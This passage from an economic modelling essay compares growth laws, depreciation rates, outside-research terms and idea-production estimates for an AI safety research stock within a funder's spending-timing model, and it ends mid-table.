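For g₀ = 0.1, R₀ = 100 and β = 0.5, this gives λ = 1 and a first inflow of 10 units. A change of unit that makes the stock's number k times as large also requires multiplying λ by k^(1−β). It is easier to avoid the problem by writing the whole term as

dR/dt = g₀R₀(R/R₀)^β

g₀ is always a yearly percentage, and R/R₀ has no unit. The first year's inflow is the same for every β, so comparing exponents shows only the effect of the exponent. Groth and colleagues write their growth equation in an equivalent form.

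Recalibrating to today's stock can still cause problems if the modeler also applies the law to the past. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a stock of 1 unit initially grows 100 percent a year. Run backward from today, the example stock reaches zero 20 years ago. Groth and colleagues do not consider such a starting date a flaw, since a growth law may hold only for one historical period. But a model that calculates R₀ from past spending would get a different R₀ under the new law and would then need a different λ. The simplest approach is to calculate today's stock with the original equation and apply the power law only from today onward.

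### A ceiling

A modeler who thinks that a field will eventually stop growing can multiply the appreciation term by the fraction of room left:

dR/dt = λR(1 − R/K)

K is the largest stock that appreciation can produce. This is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for populations with limited food or space. When the stock is small compared with K, growth is almost exponential. It slows as the stock approaches K. The solution is

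R(t) = K/(1 + ((K−R₀)/R₀)e^(−λt))

The starting rate needs recalibrating here too. With K = 400, a stock of 100 is already a quarter of K, which reduces the first inflow at λ = 0.1 from 10 units to 7.5. Raising λ to 0.133 brings it back to 10. The stock then reaches 361 after 25 years. Its yearly gain peaks at 13.3 units in about year 8, when the stock is half of K, and falls to 4.7 units by year 25.

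The multiplier follows the same curve. It rises to 1.33 by year 8, drops below 1 in year 17, and falls to 0.47 in year 25 and 0.02 in year 50. Research never goes out of date in this model, but an early purchase loses value because outsiders would eventually have produced most of it anyway. The ceiling therefore has much the same effect on a planner as rapid depreciation.

Whether the stock has a ceiling depends on what it contains. A logistic curve is reasonable for a stock of researchers, because the number of people who might join a field is limited. It is less reasonable for a stock of findings. If a field levels off at 10,000 researchers, they will continue to add findings every year, and without depreciation the stock of findings will grow roughly linearly. A ceiling on findings makes more sense if the field has a fixed list of problems and runs out of them.

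AI safety might have such a list, at least if "solved" has a clear meaning. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, which compares the effort put into alignment with that behind the steam engine and the Apollo program, guesses that the work is about 10 to 20 percent done. The ceiling would then be 5 to 10 times today's stock, or 500 to 1,000 units in the example. With the first inflow held at 10 units, the multiplier over 25 years is 0.79 at the lower ceiling and 2.6 at the higher one, so even if we accept one person's rough guess, early research could be worth either more or less than late research.

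In Cook and Corlouer's model, a ceiling of this kind would also count the same effect twice, because their S-shaped curve already makes extra research nearly worthless once success is almost certain. If the only reason for a ceiling is that the problem will have been solved, the research equation does not need one.

K is hard to estimate from early data because early growth looks exponential. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which modeled the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. For a logistic research stock, the estimate of K would not stabilize until the field was about half finished.

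Knowledge from outside the data can help. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the Zika modelers could assume that the turning point would come before then, and their estimate of the epidemic's final size improved as the assumed date got closer to the real one. For a research field, the nearest equivalents might be the number of suitably trained people or the number of jobs that institutions could fund. Both limit the number of researchers, which is another reason to put the ceiling on that number.

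Combining a ceiling K with a smaller exponent β, so that growth is λR^β(1−R/K), makes K harder to estimate. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile* fits this equation to cases and notes that the final size is sensitive to small changes in β. Users of a planning model would have to guess both β and K with little basis for either.

Adding a funder creates a further problem, because buying too much research makes some of it disappear. If purchases raise the stock to 500 when K is 400, the factor 1 − R/K becomes negative, and appreciation removes about 17 units a year. If the funder buys a steady 5 units a year, the stock settles at about 435, where appreciation removes research as fast as the funder buys it. Modelers can prevent this by setting the appreciation term to zero whenever the stock is above K.

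### A rate that fades with time

The growth rate can also depend on the date instead of the stock:

dR/dt = λ(t)R

Cook and Corlouer already treat the return on money this way. Their interest rate falls over roughly ten years, at a speed set by a parameter δ. They suggest that the spending exponent η could change over time in a similar way, at the cost of more inputs from the user. For research, a simple version is

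λ(t) = λ_end + (λ_start − λ_end)e^(−δt)

With δ = 0.1, the gap between the current rate and the final rate halves about every seven years. If the rate fades from 10 percent to zero, the stock levels off at 272 units. The ceiling in this case is e^(λ_start/δ) times the starting stock, so it depends strongly on δ. At δ = 0.05 the stock would approach 739 units, and at δ = 0.2 only 165. If the rate fades from 10 percent to −3 percent, the stock peaks at 175 units in about year 15, then falls below its starting value before year 50. This could describe a field that first attracts newcomers and later loses them while its methods go out of date.

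A growth rate that fades over time avoids the problem with units, because λ(t) is always a yearly percentage. When α is zero, the multiplier is the factor by which a stock would grow without spending, and it doesn't depend on how much the funder buys.

This last property can be a weakness. Suppose the rate is λ(t) = 0.1/(1 + 0.05t). With no spending, the stock follows the same path as the power law at β = 0.5, reaching 506 units after 25 years and 1,225 after 50, but the multiplier over 25 years is 5.06, compared with 2.25 for the power law. The multiplier is higher because an extra unit attracts outside research at the full rate for each year, whereas under the power law it also makes the field larger, which lowers the growth rate of everything else.

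So a modeler could know the entire history of a field that had no funder and still be wrong by a factor of two about the value of early research. The choice of growth law has to depend on why growth is slowing. If the field is running out of willing recruits or easy questions, the growth rate should depend on the size of the stock, and a funder who enlarges the field uses up some of its potential. If outsiders are losing interest for unrelated reasons, or conditions for research are getting worse, the growth rate should depend on the date.

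### How fast knowledge depreciates

The choice of final rate can draw on economists' attempts to measure how fast research loses value. Most had to infer this loss indirectly, but De Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2017), in *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, used a survey in which Australian inventors estimated the revenue from their inventions. It covered 2,259 patent applications filed between 1986 and 2005. Value fell by an average of 8 to 9 percent a year in the first two years, then by 1 to 5 percent a year. The published version, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (2018), gives a range of 2 to 7 percent.

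The 2017 paper also collects earlier estimates. The table groups them by method and adds the share of a unit of research that would remain after 25 years at each rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Loss per year | Share left after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| How long owners pay to renew patents | 2 to 27 percent | 61 to 0.1 percent |
| Firms' earnings or market value | −6 to 46 percent | 448 percent to almost nothing |
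| Production in whole industries | 1 to 29 percent | 78 to 0.1 percent |
| Revenue estimated by inventors, published version | 2 to 7 percent | 61 to 17 percent |
| Cook and Corlouer's default | 3 percent | 47 percent |

Every estimate is a loss except one at the firm level, which would mean that research gained value over time, but the study that produced it also found losses of up to 28 percent. The default of −0.03 is well inside the range of the inventor survey and is a slower loss than most of the indirect estimates.

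All these figures concern commercial research, and most measure the money its owner can make from it. An owner loses revenue when competitors copy an invention, but society loses nothing and may benefit. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe therefore expect the value to society to fall more slowly than the value to the owner. This matters for safety research, since its funders usually want other people to copy it. But the evidence for this difference is weak. Estimates for whole industries include some of the benefit to other firms, so they should be lower than the rest, but they do not clearly tend to be lower.

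Obsolescence is a separate cause of depreciation, and it could be faster in AI. In the 2017 study, the early loss was largest in radio, television and communication equipment, at up to 20 percent, and smallest in pharmaceuticals. AI research probably resembles electronics more than drugs in this respect. According to the study, how quickly later patents stop citing an old one is probably a better sign of technical obsolescence than revenue. A funder who cares whether future researchers will use today's results would learn more from citations to safety papers than from patent citations or revenue.

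Statistical agencies have instead asked research managers how long their results stay in use. The median answer was 6 years, or 10 years when the survey gave more weight to larger research budgets. If value falls in a straight line over that time, research loses 17 or 10 percent of its original value each year and ends up worth nothing. Exponential depreciation always leaves some value. At a constant rate of 10 percent a year, 8 percent would remain after 25 years.

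The faster loss in the first two years is easier to deal with. At 8.5 percent a year for two years and 3 percent afterward, 42 percent of a unit remains after 25 years, compared with 47 percent at a constant 3 percent. A model with a single stock cannot apply different loss rates to research of different ages, but a modeler can get nearly the same result by adding 0.9 units to the stock for each unit bought and applying a 3 percent loss rate throughout.

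Depreciation could also come all at once. If a field has a 3 percent chance each year of having to abandon its methods and start over, the expected stock is the same as under steady depreciation at 3 percent. After 25 years, an initial 100 units average 47 in both cases, but with abrupt loss the field has either all 100 or none. This difference matters if the success curve is S-shaped. When the problem is so hard that 47 units achieve almost nothing, a 47 percent chance of having 100 may be much better than having 47 for certain, but when 47 units are nearly enough, having them for certain is better. Steady depreciation leaves out this risk, so a planner who expects abrupt changes in AI methods should simulate them directly.

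### Combining a smaller exponent with depreciation

A modeler can avoid choosing a ceiling by including both growth and loss:

dR/dt = aR^β − bR

Here b is the depreciation rate and a sets the strength of outside growth. When β is below 1, depreciation eventually catches up, and the stock levels off at

K = (a/b)^(1/(1−β))

*Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* uses this equation for small clusters of cells grown from tumors. Cells divide only near the surface of a cluster but die throughout it, so deaths catch up with divisions as the cluster grows. A research field may be similar if new work appears mainly at the frontier while results everywhere go out of date.

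With β = 0.5 and b = 0.03, a must be 1.3 for the stock to grow by a net 10 units in the first year, because 3 of the 13 units gained replace losses. The stock reaches 417 after 25 years and 761 after 50, and it approaches a ceiling of 1,878. The multiplier over 25 years is 1.4.

The ceiling is very uncertain. As depreciation rises from 2 to 7 percent, the range from the inventor survey, with *a* adjusted to keep the first-year gain at 10 units, the ceiling falls from 3,600 to 590, but the stock after 25 years falls only from 444 to 336. The combined law is therefore more useful than an assumed ceiling for plans of a few decades, since the modeler can estimate depreciation from evidence and does not need to know where the field will end up.

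The last table compares what each growth law assumes and which numbers the modeler has to supply.

| Growth law | What it assumes | What the modeler must choose | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λR | Outside research is proportional to the stock forever | One yearly rate | Research explodes over several decades |
| Power law, λR^β | A larger field attracts more outside research, with diminishing returns | Initial growth rate and β | No limit to growth; results depend on the unit unless λ is recalibrated |
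| Ceiling, λR(1−R/K) | Recruits or problems run out | Initial growth rate and K | K is hard to know before the halfway point; purchases above K destroy research |
| Fading rate, λ(t)R | Growth slows with the date, whatever the field's size | First rate, last rate and speed of change | The funder's purchases never use up the field's potential |
| Constant depreciation, λ below zero | Research loses the same percentage every year and grows only through spending | One yearly rate | Leaves out outside research and sudden changes of method |
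| Power law with depreciation, aR^β − bR | Outside growth has diminishing returns while the whole stock ages | Initial growth rate, β and b | The long-run ceiling is very sensitive to b |

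## Adding research done by others as a separate term

Under most of the slower growth laws, outsiders' work still depends on the research stock, and therefore on what the planner has bought. In the example field at λ = 0.1, the 125 units that a funder buys over 25 years lead outsiders to produce another 434. Appreciation is therefore a poor model of universities that would do safety research regardless of what the planner buys.

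The dependence would also be a problem if the stock were zero, because λR would then be zero and no university would do any safety research, however worried its researchers were.

Cook and Corlouer mention three replacements: a separate inflow, a higher discount rate, and a model in which the funder only speeds up progress. Each rests on a different assumption about what outsiders do, and the value of early research depends on which assumption is right.

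### A separate inflow

The first replacement adds a term to the research equation:

dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR + y(t)

Here y(t) is the research that outsiders produce in year t, and λ can go back to describing depreciation. To see what the new term does, set α and λ to 0 and let the funder buy s units every year. If outsiders also produce a constant amount, the stock follows a straight line:

R(t) = R₀ + (s + y)t

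If their output starts at y₀ and grows at a rate g, then y(t) = y₀e^(gt). Integrating from today to year t gives

R(t) = R₀ + st + y₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g

The table applies both formulas to the field that starts with 100 units, with exponential appreciation for comparison.

| Outside research | Stock after 25 years, no funder | Stock if the funder buys 5 units a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential appreciation, λ = 0.1 | 1,218 | 1,777 | 559 |
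| Constant at 10 units a year | 350 | 475 | 125 |
| 10 units at first, growing 5 percent a year | 598 | 723 | 125 |
| 10 units at first, growing 10 percent a year | 1,218 | 1,343 | 125 |

Without a funder, the first and last rows have the same stock at every date, so adding a separate term does not by itself prevent the research explosion. After 50 years at 10 percent growth, outsiders would be producing 1,484 units a year, and the modeler would still have to identify the people doing this research.

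Adding the separate term changes the value of the funder's work. Without depreciation, one unit of research bought today is still one unit in 25 years, so the carry-forward multiplier is 1 instead of 12.2. With depreciation of 3 percent a year, the multiplier is 0.47. The history of a field that never had a funder cannot show which multiplier is right, just as it cannot show the right fading rate.

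The stock grows explosively unless y, outsiders' annual output, levels off. Suppose that output rises from 10 units a year toward 50, with the gap shrinking by 10 percent a year. Without a funder, the stock reaches 983 units after 25 years and 2,203 after 50, when exponential growth would have brought it to 14,841. If ten researchers together produce one unit a year, the outside workforce grows from 100 people toward 500. Someone who knows the field can dispute that forecast. The next section covers actual counts.

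If y is added, the starting stock R₀ also has to include outsiders' past work. Cook and Corlouer calculate R₀ from what safety funders have spent, so a user who adds y only from today onward leaves out universities' earlier research. If α is not 0, outside research also changes what the funder's money buys.

Cook and Corlouer sketched a similar term for money. In their model, the funder's capital grows only in proportion to itself, although much of the real growth came from new donors. They tried adding a separate inflow from new donors, and after preliminary experiments they were skeptical that it would change the recommendations much. This is weak evidence about outside research, because new money has no effect until the funder spends it, while outside research adds to the research stock regardless of what the funder does.

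For their second model, they suggested representing outsiders' work through prices, so that each dollar of the funder's direct work achieves more in later years. This is easy to program, but it means that a funder who stopped spending would get no benefit from anyone else's work.

### A chance that someone else solves the problem

A separate inflow term assumes that outside research accumulates steadily. A planner might instead expect that another group could solve the whole problem, leaving nothing for the planner's own research to add. If h is the yearly chance of this, the chance that nobody else has succeeded after T years is e^(−hT). After 25 years, the planner's work would keep 61 percent of its value if h is 2 percent, and 29 percent if h is 5 percent.

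The objective in Cook and Corlouer's model already contains a factor e^(−dt) for catastrophes that would make the work useless, so a user can add h to d. At the default d of 2 percent, an h of 5 percent gives a total of 7 percent, which leaves 17 percent of the value after 25 years. Their 90 percent range for d goes only up to 5 percent. When they raised d within that range, the model recommended spending more now, so representing outsiders this way favors spending sooner.

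But a catastrophe and a solution by someone else are opposite outcomes, even though they have the same effect on the equation. Suppose the planner's own research would give a 50 percent chance of success in year 25, and h is 5 percent. The discounted figure is 14 percent, but the real chance that AGI goes well is 86 percent, because there is a 71 percent chance that others have already solved the problem. If the funder cannot influence h, those 71 points are the same under every spending schedule, so leaving them out does not affect the choice of schedule. However, the model's output is then no longer the probability of success, and users cannot compare outputs across different values of h.

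Cook and Corlouer objected that the other group's success comes as a surprise, because the model leaves out everything outsiders do before they finish. The planner keeps to the same schedule until the solution arrives, whereas a real funder would read the other group's papers and could save money as the group got closer, or pay for a missing piece.

A constant h also overstates the chance of early success. Suppose the solution takes three steps, and outsiders have a 15 percent chance each year of finishing the step they are on. They need 20 years on average, the same as with a constant h of 5 percent, and their chance of finishing within 25 years is similar, at 72 percent compared with 71. But their chance of finishing within five years is only 4 percent, compared with 22 percent under the constant h. A planner who can see which steps are complete could do better still by using an h of 15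 percent once two are finished, and almost zero for the next few years if none are.

Partial progress matters even if nobody finishes before AGI arrives. The next table shows the chance of success in year 25 and leaves out influence. The chance follows an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at 500 units and has a steepness of 0.01 per unit.

| Outside research | Without the funder's 125 units | With them | Gain |
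|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 percent | 6.0 percent | 4.2 points |
| 10 units a year | 18 percent | 44 percent | 26 points |
| 30 units a year | 97 percent | 99 percent | 2 points |

Outsiders who add 10 units a year make the funder's work six times as valuable, because they bring the field to the steep part of the curve. The funder's own plan stops mattering much only when outsiders do far more than that. Discounting cannot reproduce this pattern, because it can only reduce the 4.2 points in the first row, to 2.6 at h = 2 percent or 1.2 at h = 5 percent.

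A constant h is therefore best for outside work that the planner cannot observe and that is useless until complete. Secret research inside a company might qualify, but published academic research does not.

### Bringing results forward

The third replacement treats the funder's research as something that others would have produced later. Suppose a safety result needs 200 more units of work and outsiders do 10 units a year, so they would finish in year 20. If the funder contributes 20 units, the result arrives in year 18. The funder's work makes a difference only if AGI arrives between years 18 and 20, because the result would be unfinished before year 18 even with the funder's contribution, and outsiders would have finished it without the funder by year 20.

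Suppose a funder produces a result in year 18 that others would have produced in year 20. The funder's work makes a difference only if AGI arrives between those dates. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 50 years, the chance of this is 4 percent. If having the result raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the funder has added 0.4 points. Crediting the funder with the result forever would include the full 64 percent chance that AGI arrives after year 18, giving 6.4 points, sixteen times as much.

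The speed-up depends on how much research others are doing when the result is nearly ready. In an essay on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt calculates that an extra dollar brings a solution forward by 1/N years, where N is the number of dollars others would spend in the year of the discovery. In the example, dividing the funder's 20 units by the outsiders' 10 units a year gives a speed-up of two years. If outsiders' output instead grows by 10 percent a year, they finish in year 11, and the funder's 20 units save only about eight months.

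Cotton-Barratt applied the method to nuclear fusion. With annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion once fusion works, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level, an extra dollar of research returns $22. In this calculation, each year by which fusion arrives sooner is worth about the same. For AI safety, a year's head start is valuable only in proportion to the probability that AGI arrives during that year, so a user with long timelines should place little value on getting a result in year 5 instead of year 7.

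The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to research in general in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Haggstrom (2014) mostly agrees with Bostrom's view that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier. He also describes a puzzle in which two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture in mathematics on the same day. Suppose they worked independently and the next proof would have taken another ten years. Neither team on its own brought the proof forward at all, because the other team had it too, yet together they brought it forward by ten years.

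Much of the puzzle disappears if a funder values the work before knowing the outcome. If each team has an even chance of success, adding a second team raises the chance of an early proof from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth an average of two and a half years. The two teams together are worth seven and a half years, so their separate values still do not add up to the total. A planner who controls both budgets should use the total. Cook and Corlouer's single funder controls the safety community's budgets in this way, so it should count only people outside its control as the competition.

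Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews evidence from science and patents that bears on how long a result would have taken without the funder. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. In structural biology, 2.9 percent of protein structures were worked out independently by more than one team. If 2 to 3 percent is also the chance each year that somebody else publishes a given idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent.

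Important ideas probably attract more competition. Clancy notes that the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If we assume a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds the idea, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years falls to 12 percent. But this applies to ideas that researchers can recognize as important in advance. An idea whose importance becomes clear only after it is found may go undiscovered for a long time, and safety research could easily contain both kinds.

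Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more confident that other researchers would make the same breakthroughs. They searched citation data on more than 40 million articles for influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper. For example, Watson and Crick's model of DNA and the work of Franklin and Gosling both displaced a mistaken triple-helix model. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do. Their data only weakly support this broad claim, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result, and citation data can't include breakthroughs that nobody made.

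A simple way to put the speed-up model into the research equation is to use a rate of rediscovery. If others have a chance h each year of reaching any one of the funder's results, then after T years a fraction e^(−hT) of those results still makes a difference. Only the research that the funder bought depreciates at this rate h, so the program needs to track it as a separate stock. After 25 years, about half of the funder's work still matters if h is 2 to 3 percent, and 8 percent of it does if h is 10 percent. The funder's work loses its effect gradually because others rediscover the results one at a time, whereas including h in the discount rate treats all of the work as becoming useless at once.

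This version assumes that outsiders have nothing else useful to do. *Superintelligence 29*, a guide to the chapter from an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, points out that when someone solves a problem early, the person who would have solved it later does something else instead. If that other work is just as useful, the field stays 20 units ahead permanently, and the speed-up model gives the same answer as a separate inflow, 6.4 points in the example.

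Cotton-Barratt similarly discounts the money that an early solution frees up, and suggests counting it at perhaps 80 percent of its value if other funders choose slightly worse projects. If the outsiders' replacement work is 80 percent as useful as the original result, the funder adds 5.2 points. The two models differ sixteenfold because they assume different amounts of useful work remain. A young field with many open questions is closer to the separate inflow model, while a field that needs only one or two decisive results is closer to the pure speed-up model.

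### Crowding in and crowding out

In the model so far, outsiders' contributions do not depend on what the funder does, an assumption that Cotton-Barratt calls "unresponsive funding". Funded work may instead attract others' money by showing that a subject is worthwhile, which economists call crowding in, or others may contribute less because the best opportunities have gone, which is crowding out. Cotton-Barratt expects little response in the very short term, possible crowding in over the medium term and perhaps crowding out in the long term, but treats unresponsive funding as approximately correct.

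Crowding in means that outside research should depend on the stock to some extent. Professors who bring their own laboratories into a growing field are the clearest case. A modeler can allow for them without making all outside research depend on the stock:

dR/dt = s + y(t) + cR^β

Here y(t) is research that would happen regardless of the field's size, and cR^β is research that the field attracts, with β below 1 as in the power law.

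Suppose the initial 10 units of outside research are split equally between the two groups. With β = 0.5 and a stock of 100, y = 5 and c = 0.5. If y stays constant, the stock reaches 418 units after 25 years without a funder and 568 with a funder who buys 5 units a year. The funder's 125 units therefore add 150 units to the stock, because outsiders do 25 units of work that they would not otherwise have done. Under exponential appreciation, outsiders did 434 extra units. The carry-forward multiplier over 25 years is 1.5.

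The value of c depends on the unit of research, as λ does in the power law, so it is safer to choose the first year's attracted research and calculate c from it. Using a forecast of all outside research as y would double-count the people whom the field will attract, since cR^β also counts them.

Crowding out needs a different correction because it happens when the funder spends. A grant to a professor who would have done the same work on a university salary adds nothing to the stock, unless the university uses the money it saves for something equally useful. If outsiders drop a fraction k of a unit for every unit the funder buys, the inflow s becomes (1 − k)s. In the example, a k of about one-sixth would cancel the benefit of crowding in. If the field has plenty of money but few qualified researchers, k could be much higher, because funders would mainly be hiring people away from each other's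 projects. A negative c would represent crowding out poorly, because research would then disappear every year even if the funder spent nothing.

Estimating either effect is difficult because money and researchers both go to subjects that look promising. If funded and outside research grew together in a field, there may have been crowding in, or the field may just have come to look more promising. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) addresses the same problem with government research budgets by relating private research to predicted changes in defense research, rather than to all changes in government funding. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be a large funder that entered or left for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects.

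### Which form to use

A modeler can choose by asking what outsiders would do over the planning period if the funder spent nothing:

- If they would do the same work as before, use a separate inflow y(t).
- If fewer of them would enter the field, add cR^β with β below 1.
- If they would take over part of the work that the funder would have paid for, multiply the funder's inflow by 1 − k.
- If they would reach the funder's results later and have little else useful to do, depreciate the funder's research at rate h.
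- If they might solve the whole problem without visible progress beforehand, add h to the discount rate.

Outside work may enter the model in more than one way, but each piece should be counted only once. A user who includes university research in y(t) should not also raise the discount rate to account for the chance that a university solves the problem.

When the answer is unclear, it is sensible to start with a y(t) that levels off and set c, k and h to zero. The modeler then has to forecast outside research, but not how the funder changes it. The next step is to try adding crowding in and, separately, depreciating the funder's research by 3 percent a year. In the example, crowding in raises the 25-year multiplier from 1 to 1.5 and depreciation lowers it to 0.47, both much smaller changes than the rise to 12.2 under exponential appreciation. If the recommended spending is nearly the same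 in all three versions, the modeler does not need to know which description of outsiders is right.

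## Estimating the growth law from data

When the recommended spending depends on the growth law, the modeler needs evidence on which law is right. Since the 1990s, economists have estimated how the output of new ideas depends on research effort and existing ideas. For AI safety, there are yearly counts of papers and staff. Neither source measures the appreciation rate λ directly. The economists' estimates mainly help estimate α, the stock effect on spending, and the counts mainly help estimate outside research.

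### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ A^φ I^σ

A is the level of technology. Economists often measure it by productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

The exponents σ and φ have the same roles as η and α in Cook and Corlouer's research equation, so a positive φ means that earlier ideas make new ones easier to produce. The idea production function has no term corresponding to λ, so A stays constant when I is zero.

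In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a growth model in which φ and σ both equal 1. In this model, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones generalized the equation in 1995 to allow φ below 1. When φ is below 1, growth slows if the number of researchers is constant, and steady exponential growth requires that number to grow exponentially too.

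If g_A and g_I are the growth rates of technology and research effort, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = σg_I − (1−φ)g_A

In steady growth the left side is zero, so

g_A/g_I = σ/(1−φ) = r*

The ratio r* is the returns to research. At r* = 0.25, doubling research effort eventually raises A by 19 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the ratio of growth rates equals the returns exactly only when g_A is constant. Many estimates still use the ratio of growth rates because it needs only two numbers.

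Published papers use different notation. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write the growth rate of A as θA^(−β)I^λ. Their β is 1−φ and their λ is σ, and neither is related to the appreciation exponent or the appreciation rate. A published β of 3.1 therefore means a φ of −2.1.

### US productivity

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in the US economy and several industries. It finds that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, it calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1948 to 2014 this number grew by 5.15 percent a year, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent.

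Dividing the growth rates gives returns of 0.27. The published estimates, made with a somewhat different method and assuming σ is 1, are a φ of about −2.1 and returns of 0.32. At that φ, each doubling of productivity cuts the gains from a given research workforce by 77 percent. If the number of researchers had stopped growing when productivity was rising by 1.41 percent a year, productivity would have risen by about 45 percent over the next 50 years instead of doubling.

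Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to the same data, allowing for random fluctuations in progress. They found returns of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 once they excluded fits in which more research slowed progress. But they could not estimate either exponent precisely on its own. Their best fit has a φ of −4.4 and a σ of 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8.

The exponents φ and σ are hard to separate because research effort and productivity both rose steadily. With returns of 0.27, a σ of 1 requires a φ of −2.7, and a σ of 0.3 requires a φ of −0.1. Both pairs give the same steady growth, so only departures from steady growth could distinguish them, and there were few. The correlation between effort and productivity is 0.974. As a rule of thumb, such a correlation multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05, so 67 years of data are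 equivalent to about three years for estimating φ and σ separately.

Modelers who need both exponents usually assume one of them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes returns of 1.25 for software from earlier work, assumes a σ of 0.4, and divides σ by the returns to get 0.32 for 1−φ. It allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in 1−φ.

The US data do not clearly show that σ is above zero. Erdil and colleagues got a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject the hypothesis that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If σ = 0, the equation becomes dA/dt = θA^φ, and ideas grow without any effort. If φ is also 1, that growth is exponential appreciation.

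The number of researchers rose over almost the whole period, so the data don't show what happens when research stops, and this result shouldn't be counted as evidence for appreciation. Erdil and colleagues draw the more natural conclusion that the researcher count may be a poor measure of the effort behind US productivity. They argue that anyone who believes researchers drove the growth has to believe it for other reasons.

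### Choosing what to measure

Much of the difficulty comes before any statistical analysis, in deciding what to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, which has a long record. They gave up because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they couldn't work out whose research to count.

The choice of who counts as a researcher matters most in young fields. A narrow count starts from a low base and so grows faster than a broad one, which lowers the estimated returns. For AI safety, a narrow count might include only staff at dedicated safety organizations, and a broad one everyone who works on making language models reliable.

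Measures of output can disagree just as much. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of productivity growth in China, one of 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004 and another of about zero. They differ largely because they use different economic statistics. For the same research input, the first estimate would imply substantial returns to research and the second would imply none.

Research effort also responds to a field's prospects, so cause and effect are as hard to separate here as in estimates of crowding in. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that affected progress in computer chess only by changing research effort, but did not find a convincing example.

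### Computer chess

Chess programs provide much better data than national economies. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose volunteers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day, and converted improvements in playing strength into equivalent reductions in the computing power needed. This gave them about 255 measurements of output between 2013 and 2024.

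Because testing did not rise in step with efficiency, both exponents can be estimated. The estimates are 0.52 for φ, 0.39 for σ and 0.83 for the returns, with a standard error of 0.15 on the returns. Earlier improvements therefore make further improvements easier to find, but by less than exponential growth would require. The effect of testing is statistically significant (p = 0.004). When fitted to the earlier 80 percent of the data, the equation gave the rest a likelihood about 16 times higher than a version in which effort had no effect.

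The shortcut of dividing growth rates greatly overestimates the returns here. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut fails because Stockfish was not in steady growth. With the fitted exponents, σg_I is 9 percent and (1−φ)g_A is 26 percent, so the growth rate of efficiency should be falling by about 17 percent of its own value each year. If testing kept growing at 23 percent, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19 percent a year. A young research field is also likely to be growing faster than its steady rate, so dividing its growth rates will probably overestimate the returns.

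For each of two other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of long-run progress, which they combined with deliberately vague initial assumptions. They estimated returns of 1.1 for linear programming, an optimization method, with a 90 percent range of 0.2 to 3.1. For programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, they estimated 3.5, with a range of 1.3 to 6.9. Both estimates depend on their choice to measure research effort by the number of authors on related papers.

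### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Newer studies of individual firms challenge the view that φ is far below zero. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows the patents of US firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has increased, and that patenting responds to research input at least as strongly as before. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the difficulty lies in turning ideas into economic growth. But the amount of knowledge a patent represents may vary between decades, and changes in patent law can alter the count without any change in research.

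In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used firm data from the US Census Bureau and found that the effect of research on a firm's output has risen sharply. Rivals' research has become more effective too, so each firm's results go out of date sooner and its research stock builds up more slowly. In a planning model, this suggests faster depreciation rather than the negative stock effect that Bloom and colleagues saw.

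A constant rate of depreciation would leave the ratio of growth rates unchanged, but a rising rate would make ideas look harder to find than they are. If the yearly loss had doubled from 3 to 6 percent between 1948 and 2014, the φ implied by the US growth rates, with σ at 1, would rise from −2.7 to −2.1, which is still far below zero. As with the inventor survey, a loss to a firm is not necessarily a loss to society. The firm-level results do not determine the value of φ, but they are a good reason to test faster depreciation in a planning model.

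### What the exponents imply for a planning model

A modeler can calculate the matching stock effect from r* and η as α = 1 − η/r*. The table gives α for the low, default and high values of η in Cook and Corlouer's model, using three of the estimated returns.

| Spending exponent, η | α at US returns (0.25) | α at chess returns (0.83) | α at logic-solver returns (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
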